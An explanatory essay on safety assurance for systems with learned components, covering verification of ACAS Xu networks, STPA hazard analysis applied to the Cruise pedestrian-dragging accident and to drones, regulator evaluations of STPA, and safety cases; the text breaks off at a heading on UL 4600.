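Statistics can help a little with the unknown part. Suppose that in a million miles of driving, testers meet 200 kinds of odd situation exactly once each. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for codebreaking estimates the chance of meeting a new kind in the next mile as 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000. The developer can conclude from this that the search is far from finished, but can't learn what the new situations will be or how many of them could kill someone.

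ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds AI-specific guidance on deriving safety requirements for a learned component, managing its data, and assembling the evidence. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before its members agree on a full standard.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York wrote *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) to connect this sort of evidence to a safety argument. Its six stages cover the component's role, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developer fills in a template that ties claims to evidence. For a pedestrian detector, the claim that the car will stop in time leads to a claim about how far away and in what lighting the network must detect people. That claim needs evidence that the training data include those conditions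 and that the network passed independent tests in them. If the data contain no wheelchair users, an assessor can see which claim that weakens.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2023), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues completed all six stages for a pedestrian emergency-braking system. They worked in a simulator, with a deliberately minimal operational design domain.

### Proving something about every input

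A test checks one input at a time, but formal verification can cover every input in a stated range. The tiny braking network with output s(10*a* + 10*b* − 15) is small enough to verify by hand. Let *a* and *b* take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose that the output must stay below 0.5 whenever *a* is at most 0.2. The largest possible value in the brackets is:

10 × 0.2 + 10 × 1 − 15 = −3

Since s(−3) is about 0.05, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. In the badly trained version, which has −5 in place of −15, the same sum is 7 and the output is almost 1. So *a* = 0.2, *b* = 1 is a counterexample, and the proof attempt has revealed the error that a test with full coverage missed.

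Researchers have applied the same idea most often to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in under three megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

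In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked properties such as the requirement that a network must not choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, with both aircraft flying fast. Each network has 300 units that either output zero or pass their input on. If engineers knew which units were doing which, they could reduce the network to simple linear equations, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex program rules out huge groups of these combinations at once. It proved the property for all 42 networks tested, in about eight hours, and found a counterexample to a different property in another test.

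Such a proof establishes only what the property states. At the speeds in this property, the aircraft would meet in less than a second, so the proof rules out a glaring error but does not show that the system prevents collisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) modelled whole encounters and found collisions even with perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flew straight.

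Proofs also tend to treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. Jia and Rinard (2021) found inputs on which rounding broke a verification program's guarantee. This is a good reason for EASA to require separate checks on the implementation.

### Why the proof does not carry over to pedestrians

Network size is less of an obstacle than it was. Current programs usually settle the ACAS Xu questions in seconds. Since 2022, the research community's annual verification competition has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly ten thousand times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The leading programs have proved some properties of VGG-16, but only for very small changes to particular images.

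The harder problem is stating the property to be proved. Engineers can write "1,500 to 1,800 feet away" as a range of numbers, but they have no such definition of a pedestrian. Verifiers therefore usually start from one labelled photograph and prove that no slight change to its pixels will alter the classification. This proof is useful, especially if someone might tamper with the image, but it does not cover a different person in a different coat, because that changes the pixels more than slightly.

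One way round this is to let a second network generate the images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a network to generate what an aircraft's camera would see from a given position and heading on a runway. They joined it to the steering network, so that the combined network took a few numbers as input, and proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a patch of ice if the generator never draws one.

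Learning assurance works best for components like the cruise-altitude and collision-avoidance networks. They take a few measured numbers as input, their weights are frozen, and each replaces an existing calculation that engineers can use to check its answers. For such components, the new standards can recover much of the evidence that traceable code used to provide, and proofs can sometimes establish more than testing could. A pedestrian detector also has frozen weights, but no existing calculation can check its answers, so people have to label the correct answer for each image.

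EASA also expects developers to detect inputs that fall outside the data, but somebody has to decide what counts as outside. Valentin raises the case of two features that appear in training in every combination except one. Suppose the runway network was trained on wet runways only by day, and on dry runways by day and night. If a wet runway at night counts as outside the data, the system will reject many scenes it could have handled. If it doesn't, the pilot will be relying on the network in conditions that nobody has tested.

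## How does Leveson's alternative, STPA, work?

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the accidents that people want to prevent, whereas engineers who follow the machine-learning standards start with a network and try to show how well it performs. The STPA analyst uses those accidents to work out limits on what each part of the system may do, whether that part is a valve, a neural network, a pilot or a regulator. For example, an engineer can write that a car must not drive off with somebody underneath it, without having to define "pedestrian". If limits like this can keep a system safe, a full specification of its behaviour matters much less.

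### Safety as a control problem

Fault-tree analysts study a system's parts separately and then combine the results. According to Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook (2018), this works only if the parts act independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, and have no feedback loops between them. These conditions hold for weight, since a machine weighs as much as its parts, but often not for safety. For example, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. On Washington state's car ferries, the motion of the boats triggered the devices. Although nothing had broken, the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

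STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, treats safety as a property of the whole system and accidents as the result of inadequate control. A controller is anyone or anything that gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses each command using a decision rule and a process model, which is its current picture of the process. In a person, the process model is a mental model.

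A wrong process model probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Missing feedback can mislead people in the same way. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals in a flight simulator, although the certified aircraft used the same pedals. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Stronger pedals would have hidden the problem, and the better remedy was to add the missing movement.

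Controllers are arranged in layers. On an airliner, software controls the brakes, the crew controls the software, and air traffic controllers direct the crew. Airlines and regulators set rules for all of them. Commands pass down through the layers and feedback passes up. Near the top, a command may be a budget or a permit, and feedback may be an accident report. The FAA's approval of the 737 MAX fits this structure, since Boeing's out-of-date documents left the regulator with a wrong model of MCAS.

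STAMP also covers broken parts. A failed sensor is one of many reasons control can be inadequate, and an STPA analyst should find it along with the others.

### From losses to constraints

The analyst first asks stakeholders which losses they will not accept. Death and injury usually come first, but a failed mission or a ruined reputation can also count. The analyst then identifies the hazards that could lead to those losses. A hazard must be a state that the designers can influence and never want. For a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material qualifies, but wind blowing towards a city does not. "Brake failure" does not qualify either, because it is one cause of a hazard, such as an aircraft coming too close to something on the ground. An analyst who starts from that cause may overlook the others.

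Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that must hold to prevent the hazard. If the hazard is that two aircraft come too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance apart. A further constraint is that if they don't, somebody or something must detect the problem and prevent a collision.

STPA analysts do not estimate how likely each hazard is. Leveson argues that nobody can know this before a design exists, and she says that teams on real projects often dismiss a hazard as extremely unlikely when there are plausible ways for it to arise. As a result, the method gives little help with priorities. Analysts can rank the losses, but two hazards that could each kill someone rank equally even if one is a thousand times more likely.

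Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, through which commands and with what feedback. Sometimes the drawing alone reveals a flaw, such as a controller that has to decide without the information it needs. An arrow from one controller to another does not mean that the second will obey. The diagram also doesn't show which parts are physically close together, so it would not reveal that one leak could soak both fuel computers. Engineers would still need aviation's checks on each zone of the aircraft.

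The analyst then checks each command in the diagram for four types of unsafe control action. The controller may withhold the command, give it, mistime it, or hold it for the wrong duration. Whether any of these is unsafe depends on context. An aircraft needs its brakes after landing, for example, but must not apply them during a normal takeoff. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete. The claim is plausible for commands, but it does not extend to contexts, which people still have to think of.

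Analysts may not drop an unsafe control action just because a backup exists or a person is likely to correct it. Under this rule, Boeing's engineers would have had to record MCAS's unwanted nose-down command and look for ways to prevent it, however well they expected pilots to cope.

Finally, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe control action to a loss scenario, which explains how that action could happen. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad decision rule, received an unsafe command from another controller, or relied on a wrong process model. The analyst also looks for ways a safe command could have no effect, as when an aircraft brakes on a wet runway and slides.

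Scenarios can involve several controllers. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe a drone that abandons a landing when it is too low on fuel to try again. Its software has no direct measurement of crosswind near the ground, so it estimates the crosswind from how far the drone slips sideways at altitude, and the estimate is too high. The human operator could force a landing but waits while the fuel runs down, because they have a report that the wind on the ground is fine and confirmation that the drone will land. Both decisions are reasonable given the information each controller has, and better crosswind feedback could have prevented the conflict.

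Engineers can invert each unsafe control action, as they do each hazard, to get a constraint on one controller. For example, the automatic brake must not operate during a normal takeoff. They can trace that constraint back to the hazard and the loss. They can start with a diagram of one controller, one command and one process, and add the rest as they design the system, so safety work can begin early, as Leveson asks.

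### Should the car pull over?

In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran over a woman, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. The decision to pull over is a good test of how STPA's steps fit together, although anyone who analyzes it now already knows which context to look for.

An analyst might start with two losses, injury to people and serious disruption to traffic or emergency services. The second was a live issue in San Francisco. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, mentions dozens of complaints from the city's emergency crews about robotaxis that blocked roads or got in the way at incidents. The losses lead to two hazards:

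- The car moves while a person is under it or in its way.
- The car stands in a traffic lane.

The matching constraints conflict after some collisions, when the car cannot both stay still and clear the lane, so somebody has to decide in advance which constraint takes priority. Staying still seems the better choice when a person may be in danger, because moving the car could crush their leg, while clearing the lane can usually wait a few minutes. The car then needs a further constraint to address the hazard of blocking the lane, such as switching on its warning lights and calling for help.

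The collision software is the controller in the control loop, and the car's movement is the process it controls. The software can command the car to pull over or to stay still. Its process model has to cover what the car hit, where the impact was, whether anyone is underneath or nearby, and whether the car is already at the side of the road. Feedback comes from impact sensors, cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers), the wheels and a stored map. In the layer above, remote staff receive video and can give the car guidance. Above them are the engineers and managers who choose the rules, and then the regulators who grant permits.

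The four types of unsafe control action for the command "pull over" might look like this:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | After a light scrape, the car stays in a fast lane although nobody is near it | Stands in traffic |
| Given | The car pulls over while a person is under it | Moves with a person in danger |
| Mistimed | The car starts to pull over while a passenger is still climbing out | Moves with a person in danger |
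| Held for the wrong duration | The car stops halfway with its rear still in the lane | Stands in traffic |

The Cruise car pulled over while a woman was under it because its software had misidentified where the car was hit. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose its response partly by the location of the impact. It worked out this location from the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand, according to the Exponent analysis that Cruise filed with a state regulator. At that moment the lidar detected little of the woman except a raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact and the car pulled over. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact.

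Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have changed the software's response, because after a collision it already treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The process model had the wrong location for her.

The car had no sensor underneath, so some of the feedback that could have corrected the model did not exist. Other feedback arrived, but the software could not interpret it. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without classifying or tracking them. About four seconds after the impact, a front wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's motion. The software eventually stopped the car because of the mismatch between its wheels, but it never identified a trapped person as the cause. Remote staff could see the video only once the car was moving.

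The decision rule was also at fault. Losing track of a pedestrian a few feet away should have been a reason to stay put, but the software in effect treated the lack of any sign of a person underneath as evidence that nobody was there.

An analyst can extend the scenario to include the company itself. Cruise had been receiving complaints about blocked lanes for months, but it had little experience of cars moving when they should have stayed still. Koopman suspects that the complaints led to the pull-over rule, though the public reports do not confirm this. When staff first analysed the accident, some called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a car throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable.

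The unsafe control action can be restated as a constraint: after any collision that may have involved a person, the car must not move until the software or a remote operator has confirmed that nobody is underneath it or in its path. Koopman draws almost the same lesson from the accident. To meet the constraint, the car would need a way to check the space beneath it, such as an extra sensor or software that recognises limbs in the existing camera images. It would also need to keep a record of anyone it had recently lost track of, and to treat a space as occupied when it could not tell whether anyone was there. Remote operators would need live video, and a time limit for responding because the car may be standing in traffic while it waits.

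Cruise responded with a software update, which it told regulators would have kept the car still in this accident. That may be true, but a programmer could achieve this by correcting the car's estimate of where the impact occurred. The car could then still move in other cases where it had not detected a person underneath.

Testing would probably not have exposed the problem in time. Cruise estimated that a collision of this sort, with a risk of serious injury, would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million. If the true interval was 10 million miles, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million was:

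1 − e^(−5/10) ≈ 39%

If the interval was 100 million miles, the chance was about 5%. An analyst with a table of commands could have raised the question before any driving began.

The analyst also would only have had to ask when pulling over could hurt someone, without imagining the other driver, the woman's path through the air or the hidden lidar view. A person under the car is a fairly obvious answer. But Cruise's engineers would have filled in the table, and a team that found the accident "unrealistic" after it had happened might well have left that row out.

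### When the controller is a neural network

Cruise's engineers had chosen the pull-over rule, so an investigator could find it and explain its flaw. A learned controller may have no such rule to inspect. The analyst can still list the losses, hazards and dangerous commands, but cannot read a decision rule or a process model from the weights to explain why the controller would give one of those commands.

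In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt the method for reinforcement learning by replacing much of this reasoning with experiments. Their example is a simulated delivery drone that flies through a forest. A single network turns sensor readings into flight commands, with no separate part for avoiding trees, so they divide the mission rather than the controller into phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For each phase they ask how the drone's behaviour could be unsafe. It might fail to avoid a tree, swerve when there is no tree, react too late, or turn too little.

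They then disturb the simulation to see when these things happen. With one tree in the way, the drone's success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues used the results to change the training, adding practice in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they have not yet reported whether these changes worked. They acknowledge that the tests show which conditions go with failure but not what the network is doing, and that the tests can miss rare cases. Much of the method is therefore well-organised testing, with STPA supplying the list of things to test for.

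One of their results shows why finding a constraint does not prove that a learned component obeys it. The drone was supposed to stay at least 0.25 metres from every obstacle. In 20 runs in still air, it always got past the tree but sometimes came too close, even though the designers had written the constraint down and included basic safety limits in its training. Twenty successes are also weak evidence about crashes, since they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if conditions closely match its training. That seems too generous, because the drone failed one run in 20 at that wind speed.

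A training penalty for violating the constraint doesn't guarantee that a network will satisfy it either. The network may still learn to violate the constraint if taking a shorter route adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

Bowers and Thomas took a different approach with a real aircraft, a large unmanned jet called the XQ-58A. In July 2023, US Air Force testers flew it under the control of neural networks that had learned to fly in simulation. Before the flight, the team used STPA on the arrangements around the networks. They treated the networks as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the other controllers could keep the aircraft safe.

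There were several of these. Limiters cut off any command that was too large, and another mechanism disabled the network if the aircraft went outside set speeds or altitudes. A remote pilot could also take over at any time. The analysis turned up three weaknesses:

- The limiters checked the size of each command separately. They could not stop a dangerous combination of commands, or a series of commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely.
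- Testers could not easily change the speeds and altitudes at which the automatic cutoff operated, so they could not try it out without flying up to the real limits.
- The remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but this did not always mean that the network was in control.

None of these findings required any knowledge of the network's weights. A person studying only the network would never see a problem like the one with the pilot's display, and better training data would not have fixed it. Bowers and Thomas judged the safety arrangements effective but imperfect. The design was already fixed when they analysed it, so they had to deal with some of the problems through what they call "band-aids", and they recommend using STPA during design. Leveson's complaint about late assurance applied here even though the analysts were using her method.

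### What engineers still have to know in advance

STPA does not require engineers to specify how a system should behave in every situation. The XQ-58A team, for example, never had to specify the right manoeuvre for each moment of the flight. This is an advantage over a process in which every later step depends on complete requirements, and it is why STPA can be useful for learned components.

STPA does require people to know which losses matter. This is rarely difficult for cars and aircraft, since nearly everyone agrees that death and injury matter. But as the pull-over example shows, people may disagree about how to weigh a blocked road against a small risk to a pedestrian.

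STPA also needs an adequate control structure. The diagram can be rough at first, but an analyst will not examine a controller that is missing from it. If the remote staff had been left out of the Cruise example, nobody would have asked how quickly they received the video. Open environments are also a problem, because a city street can always produce another context in which a command is dangerous. Starting from a short list of commands makes the search more manageable than listing every possible scene would, but does not make it complete.

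The constraints must also be enforceable, which means that some part of the system must be able to detect when a constraint is about to be broken and act in time. That part need not be the learned component. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, used STPA to find constraints for an aircraft that a neural network flies in formation. A separate run-time assurance system is meant to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Such a system can work from measured distances and positions, which engineers know how to specify.

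Engineers can make the pull-over constraint enforceable in a similar way by replacing "do not move with a person underneath" with "do not move with anything underneath", so that nobody has to define a person. A plastic bag under the car would cause a needless wait, but that is tolerable. This does not work at 30 miles per hour, because a car that braked hard for every bag and cloud of steam would endanger the traffic behind it. "Do not drive into a person" is an easy constraint to write, but to enforce it in normal driving, the car still has to tell people from bags, and it relies on the learned pedestrian detector to do so.

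## What evidence is there that STPA finds what other methods miss?

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, analysts using STPA found all the accident causes the other methods found, plus many more, with less effort. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, point out that the handbook gives no direct references for this claim. Researchers and regulators have since published several comparisons, and Thomas was involved in many of the favourable ones.

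### The FAA's evaluation

The FAA sponsored a detailed evaluation, published in July 2024 and reissued with a minor correction in May 2025. About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with experts from EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority (ANAC) and the UN aviation agency (ICAO). More than 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes an evaluation of STPA on real systems that had already been through the standard development and safety process. The participants first listed the questions they wanted answered about STPA, then received some training and applied it to the systems. They saw records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service only after applying STPA, so they could compare their findings with both the original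 analyses and the actual events.

One example was software that protects an aircraft from an engine stuck at high thrust. During an abandoned takeoff, a stuck engine can push the aircraft off the runway, so the software shuts the engine down. The same shutdown command in flight could leave the aircraft without enough thrust to keep flying. An STPA analyst therefore asks what could make the software register that the aircraft is on the ground with a stuck engine when neither is true.

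vanHoudt and Thomas, in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, list three catastrophic flaws that came out of this work, all in certified systems. Each could make software shut down both engines. One required two failures and another required only one. The third required none, because three systems could interact badly if the pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

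Software of this kind had shut down both engines of an aircraft in 2016, causing only delays, and it did so again on another aircraft in 2018. The second aircraft landed but was stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Mechanics found no broken part. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly matched the STPA findings.

This is good evidence that STPA can expose dangerous flaws that certification has missed, even when the analysts are fairly new to it, but weaker evidence that STPA is better than the alternatives. In 2014, analysts using STPA on a Rolls-Royce engine control system had found a catastrophic flaw and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, so this was already a promising kind of system to choose. No second team repeated the conventional analysis with the same time and coaching, so some of the improvement may have come from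 having new people look at an old design.

At the end, the participants answered the questions they had started with:

| Question | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is STPA a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about software? | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Does it add to current practice for future technologies, such as greater autonomy? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| Should it be part of safety assessment? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
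| Will it be? | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| Would it catch the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice? | 69% | 6% | 25% |

The percentages would fit 16 respondents. If so, 11 thought STPA would do better on the 737 MAX, one disagreed and four did not answer. Some had missed part of the discussion of the accidents because it overran. They all knew how the accidents had happened, so it is hard to judge what an analyst would have noticed beforehand. The answer about future technologies is also a prediction, since the engine flaws were in ordinary software.

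The participants gave their own opinions, and their agencies took no official position. Nobody used STPA on a full certification project. Thomas helped write the handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors, so neither was a neutral judge. They say an STPA team typically needs a facilitator with years of experience on large projects and has limited success without one.

### Why regulators rarely see the results

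The participants said companies have little or no incentive to tell regulators about problems they find by using methods that regulators do not require. A company that reports such a problem may delay its certification and attract scrutiny that a competitor using only the standard methods would avoid. The FAA has no guidance for preparing or reviewing an STPA submission, and its staff need experience with real projects before they can write it. Managers at the defence contractor L3Harris were reluctant to adopt STPA without government rules or guidance on it.

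Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, successfully proposed STPA as an alternative way to comply with an aviation security standard.

The same incentives distort the published evidence. Thomas and Van Houdt summarise about 60 evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation, almost all favourable. But a company may withhold its most alarming findings, and it has little reason to publish an analysis that found nothing new.

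### A fire at a fertilizer plant

The chemical industry's usual method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a design and uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to ask what would happen if something deviated from the plan. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, says very few scientific studies have compared HAZOP with STPA, and considers a 2022 study of a fertilizer plant the best of them.

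Before a plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team examined its system for removing carbon dioxide and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team had not identified the need to close a gas supply valve when one of the plant's reactors, the methanator, shut down. An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant opened. Its recommendations would have prevented the fire. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well.

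This result is impressive, but the test could not have favored HAZOP. Suppose two methods each miss 10 of 100 hazards, independently and at random. If both are tested only on the hazards the first one missed, the first will score zero and the second about 90%, although they are equally good. The fertilizer study used an accident that the HAZOP team had already missed. If the team had foreseen it, the plant would probably have fixed the problem, and there would have been no fire to test STPA against. The study shows that STPA can catch something HAZOP missed, but not how often the reverse happens. Thomas was one of the study's four authors, according to the abstract listed by MIT.

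### What more independent comparisons found

Heikkilä and colleagues, at the Finnish research centre VTT, had separate teams apply STPA and HAZOP to autonomous vehicles that move containers around a port among trucks and pedestrians. The teams took about the same time and identified mostly similar scenarios. The overlap makes sense because HAZOP's guide words resemble STPA's four types of unsafe control action.

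They did see one important difference, which is that HAZOP analysts look for deviations from the intended design, so the method does not prompt them to question the design itself. STPA analysts also ask when a command would be dangerous even if everything worked as intended. This difference supports Leveson's main argument, although it did not lead to a very different list in this case. Only one of the three people on the STPA team had used the method before, and there were no accident records to check the lists against.

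Other researchers have compared STPA with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the component-by-component method that might have exposed the 737 MAX's reliance on one sensor. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 comparison on a collision-avoidance system for cars, in which STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more component failures. If the paper's summary is right, the handbook's claim that STPA always finds everything the other methods find is false.

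Elizebeth and colleagues also cite five studies to show that STPA found everything the older methods did and more. One is their own comparison of STPA with fault trees for an electronic braking system. Another is the VTT study, which did not conclude this. In it, Heikkilä and colleagues said they could not tell from earlier research whether either method was clearly better.

The comparisons that most favour STPA over the older failure-based methods come from people with close ties to STPA. In 2020 Thomas reported that separate expert teams had analysed a cooling system, each using one method (STPA, fault trees or FMEA), and that only the STPA team found the flaws behind real catastrophic events. A 2017 study by MIT and the US Air Force of an unmanned aircraft whose controllers had to coordinate with one another found that a functional hazard assessment, the first step in conventional aircraft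 certification, missed well over half of the dangerous scenarios identified by the STPA analysis. Because the scenarios came from that analysis, the comparison was bound to favour STPA.

### Trials at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to know whether its staff could learn to review STPA analyses from the companies it licenses. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, reports that 59 staff members attended seminars and workshops. They found real control system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked.

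The staff also wrote that they were concerned about safety systems without a differently designed backup, where a company might argue that STPA had identified all the significant hazards. The NRC had no specific criteria for judging such an analysis or the people who performed it.

In 2023 the staff practised on a digital system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency, using documents based mainly on a withdrawn reactor design. Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues report in *STPA Adoption Hurdles* (2024) that the documents were extensive but lacked key information, especially about what human operators would do and why. This fits Leveson's complaint that conventional safety work neglects people. The missing information also means that companies would have to supply more early in licensing, and the NRC had not decided exactly what to ask for.

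### How much work does it create?

Elizebeth and colleagues analysed flights between London and Silverstone by electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft (eVTOLs). They identified 317 unsafe control actions by pilots, air traffic controllers, regulators and others. This was too many to pursue, so they selected 110 for further analysis, found 377 possible causes and wrote 432 requirements to address them. At the same rate, all 317 would have produced about 1,250 requirements. These numbers come from a fairly coarse analysis that treated the aircraft as a black box and assumed a pilot on board.

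Removing duplicates and lower-priority requirements left 124, of which 56 were not covered by existing aviation rules and procedures. Twenty-seven of those 56 also applied to today's helicopters. Some of the gaps look valuable to know about, such as air traffic controllers having no way to know that another aircraft had left its planned route, so that they might clear an eVTOL into its path. Others are rather vague, such as a requirement that the regulator train its staff adequately. The number of gaps is therefore a poor measure of how much safety the analysis added.

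### Finding hazards and preventing accidents

None of these studies measured whether using STPA led to fewer accidents. Identifying a hazard helps only if somebody acts on it and the remedy works. For example, analysts had identified the engine software flaws and suitable remedies by 2014, in a system with the same purpose, but other aircraft still entered service with similar flaws. Thomas and Van Houdt say that nobody made any changes after the first double shutdown. Changes to the software and procedures came only after the second, and they matched the remedies identified years earlier.

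According to the summary of a January 2026 paper by Leveson, also on MIT's list, many industries, particularly aviation, use a system-theoretic approach to reduce accident rates significantly. But aviation regulators do not require STPA, and the industry built its safety record largely with the methods Leveson criticises. To isolate the effect of STPA, researchers would need to compare similar systems designed with and without it, and serious aircraft accidents are too rare for this to give a quick answer. Researchers could more easily count the design flaws that emerge late in development or in the first years of service.

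### Objections and replies

Critics object that STPA gives no probabilities. The NRC, for example, asks what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Thomas replies that the first question has been the hardest for networked digital systems, and that STPA findings can also help estimate likelihood. Leveson goes further and defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints. A 2021 MIT thesis by Gregorian and Yoo turns a similar idea into a ranking based on the effectiveness of the remedies instead of the likelihood of the hazard.

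These replies are convincing for a design flaw that engineers can remove cheaply. They are less helpful when remedies compete for money, because a weak control against a once-in-a-century event could rank above a better control against something that happens every day. In the eVTOL study, experts scored likelihood, among other factors, when choosing which unsafe control actions to pursue. Their scores for the same action often differed considerably, so the researchers used simulations to account for the disagreement.

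Another objection is that nobody can test whether an STPA analysis is complete. Heikkilä and colleagues found it very hard to judge whether a control structure included everything it should, because analysts simplify the diagram on purpose. STPA does have an advantage for reviewers, who can trace each scenario back to a command, a hazard and a loss, and can see if the analyst skipped a command. HAZOP and fault trees have no test of completeness either. These are good reasons to use STPA alongside the other methods, but they don't justify leaving out a backup system on the assumption that STPA has found everything.

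STPA's results also depend on the analyst, as Elizebeth and colleagues acknowledge. They reduced the variation by giving analysts a template of possible causes. Thomas says that at the NRC, small teams with varied backgrounds could reach consistent results, and HAZOP depends heavily on its facilitator too. Leveson adds that many published comparisons are unfair because they set HAZOP experts against STPA beginners. She has a point, but if supporters can blame every poor result on inexperience, their claims become hard to test. Regulators will also receive analyses from teams of ordinary ability. The NRC staff suggested that the agency's licensing of reactor operators could be a model for checking STPA analysts' competence.

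## Do safety cases solve the problem?

STPA gives engineers a list of constraints, but someone still has to decide whether the finished system is safe enough to use. A certifier can compare the developer's evidence for a new fuel computer with a detailed standard, but there may be no such standard for a driverless taxi. The taxi's developer can instead write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

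Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. They spread in Britain after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that offshore operators produce them, and regulations made this mandatory in 1992, according to the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

In Rushby's view, the committee that writes an ordinary standard is in effect building a generic safety case for a class of systems. It uses the safety case's argument to decide what evidence to demand, but usually doesn't write the argument down. When a system is too new to belong to such a class, the developer has to supply the argument. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, describe a British defence model in which less familiar problems and solutions call for more argument and evidence. They suggest that a clearer argument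 might do very little for the wheel-braking software of a piloted airliner, but reduce accidents involving software that taxis an unmanned aircraft. Nobody has tested either idea.

### From claim to evidence

Suppose that a company wants to run driverless taxis in one district of a city. One thread of its safety case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The taxi is acceptably safe to carry passengers in this district without a driver |
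| Argument | The company has found the hazards and reduced the risk from each to an acceptable level |
| Claim about one hazard | After a collision, the taxi does not move while anyone is under it |
| Argument | A sensor detects anything under the taxi, and the software holds the brakes until the space is clear |
| Evidence | Results of sensor tests and brake tests |

The sensor results would have to show how often the sensor misses an object and how often it reports one that isn't there. A draft of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, required both figures for claims about perception, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). False alarms matter here because each one leaves a taxi standing in traffic. If the sensor relies on a learned component, AMLAS can supply that branch of the argument.

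A reviewer can challenge any row, for example by asking whether the testers used only adult-sized dummies. Doubt about whether the company has found all the hazards would weaken the main claim even if the sensor were perfect.

A long argument also needs high confidence in each of its claims. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) explain in *Assurance 2.0* that if independent claims together guarantee the main claim, the assessor can multiply the confidence in each to get the confidence in the main claim. With 20 claims, each held with 99% confidence, that is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

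### What UL 4600 asks for

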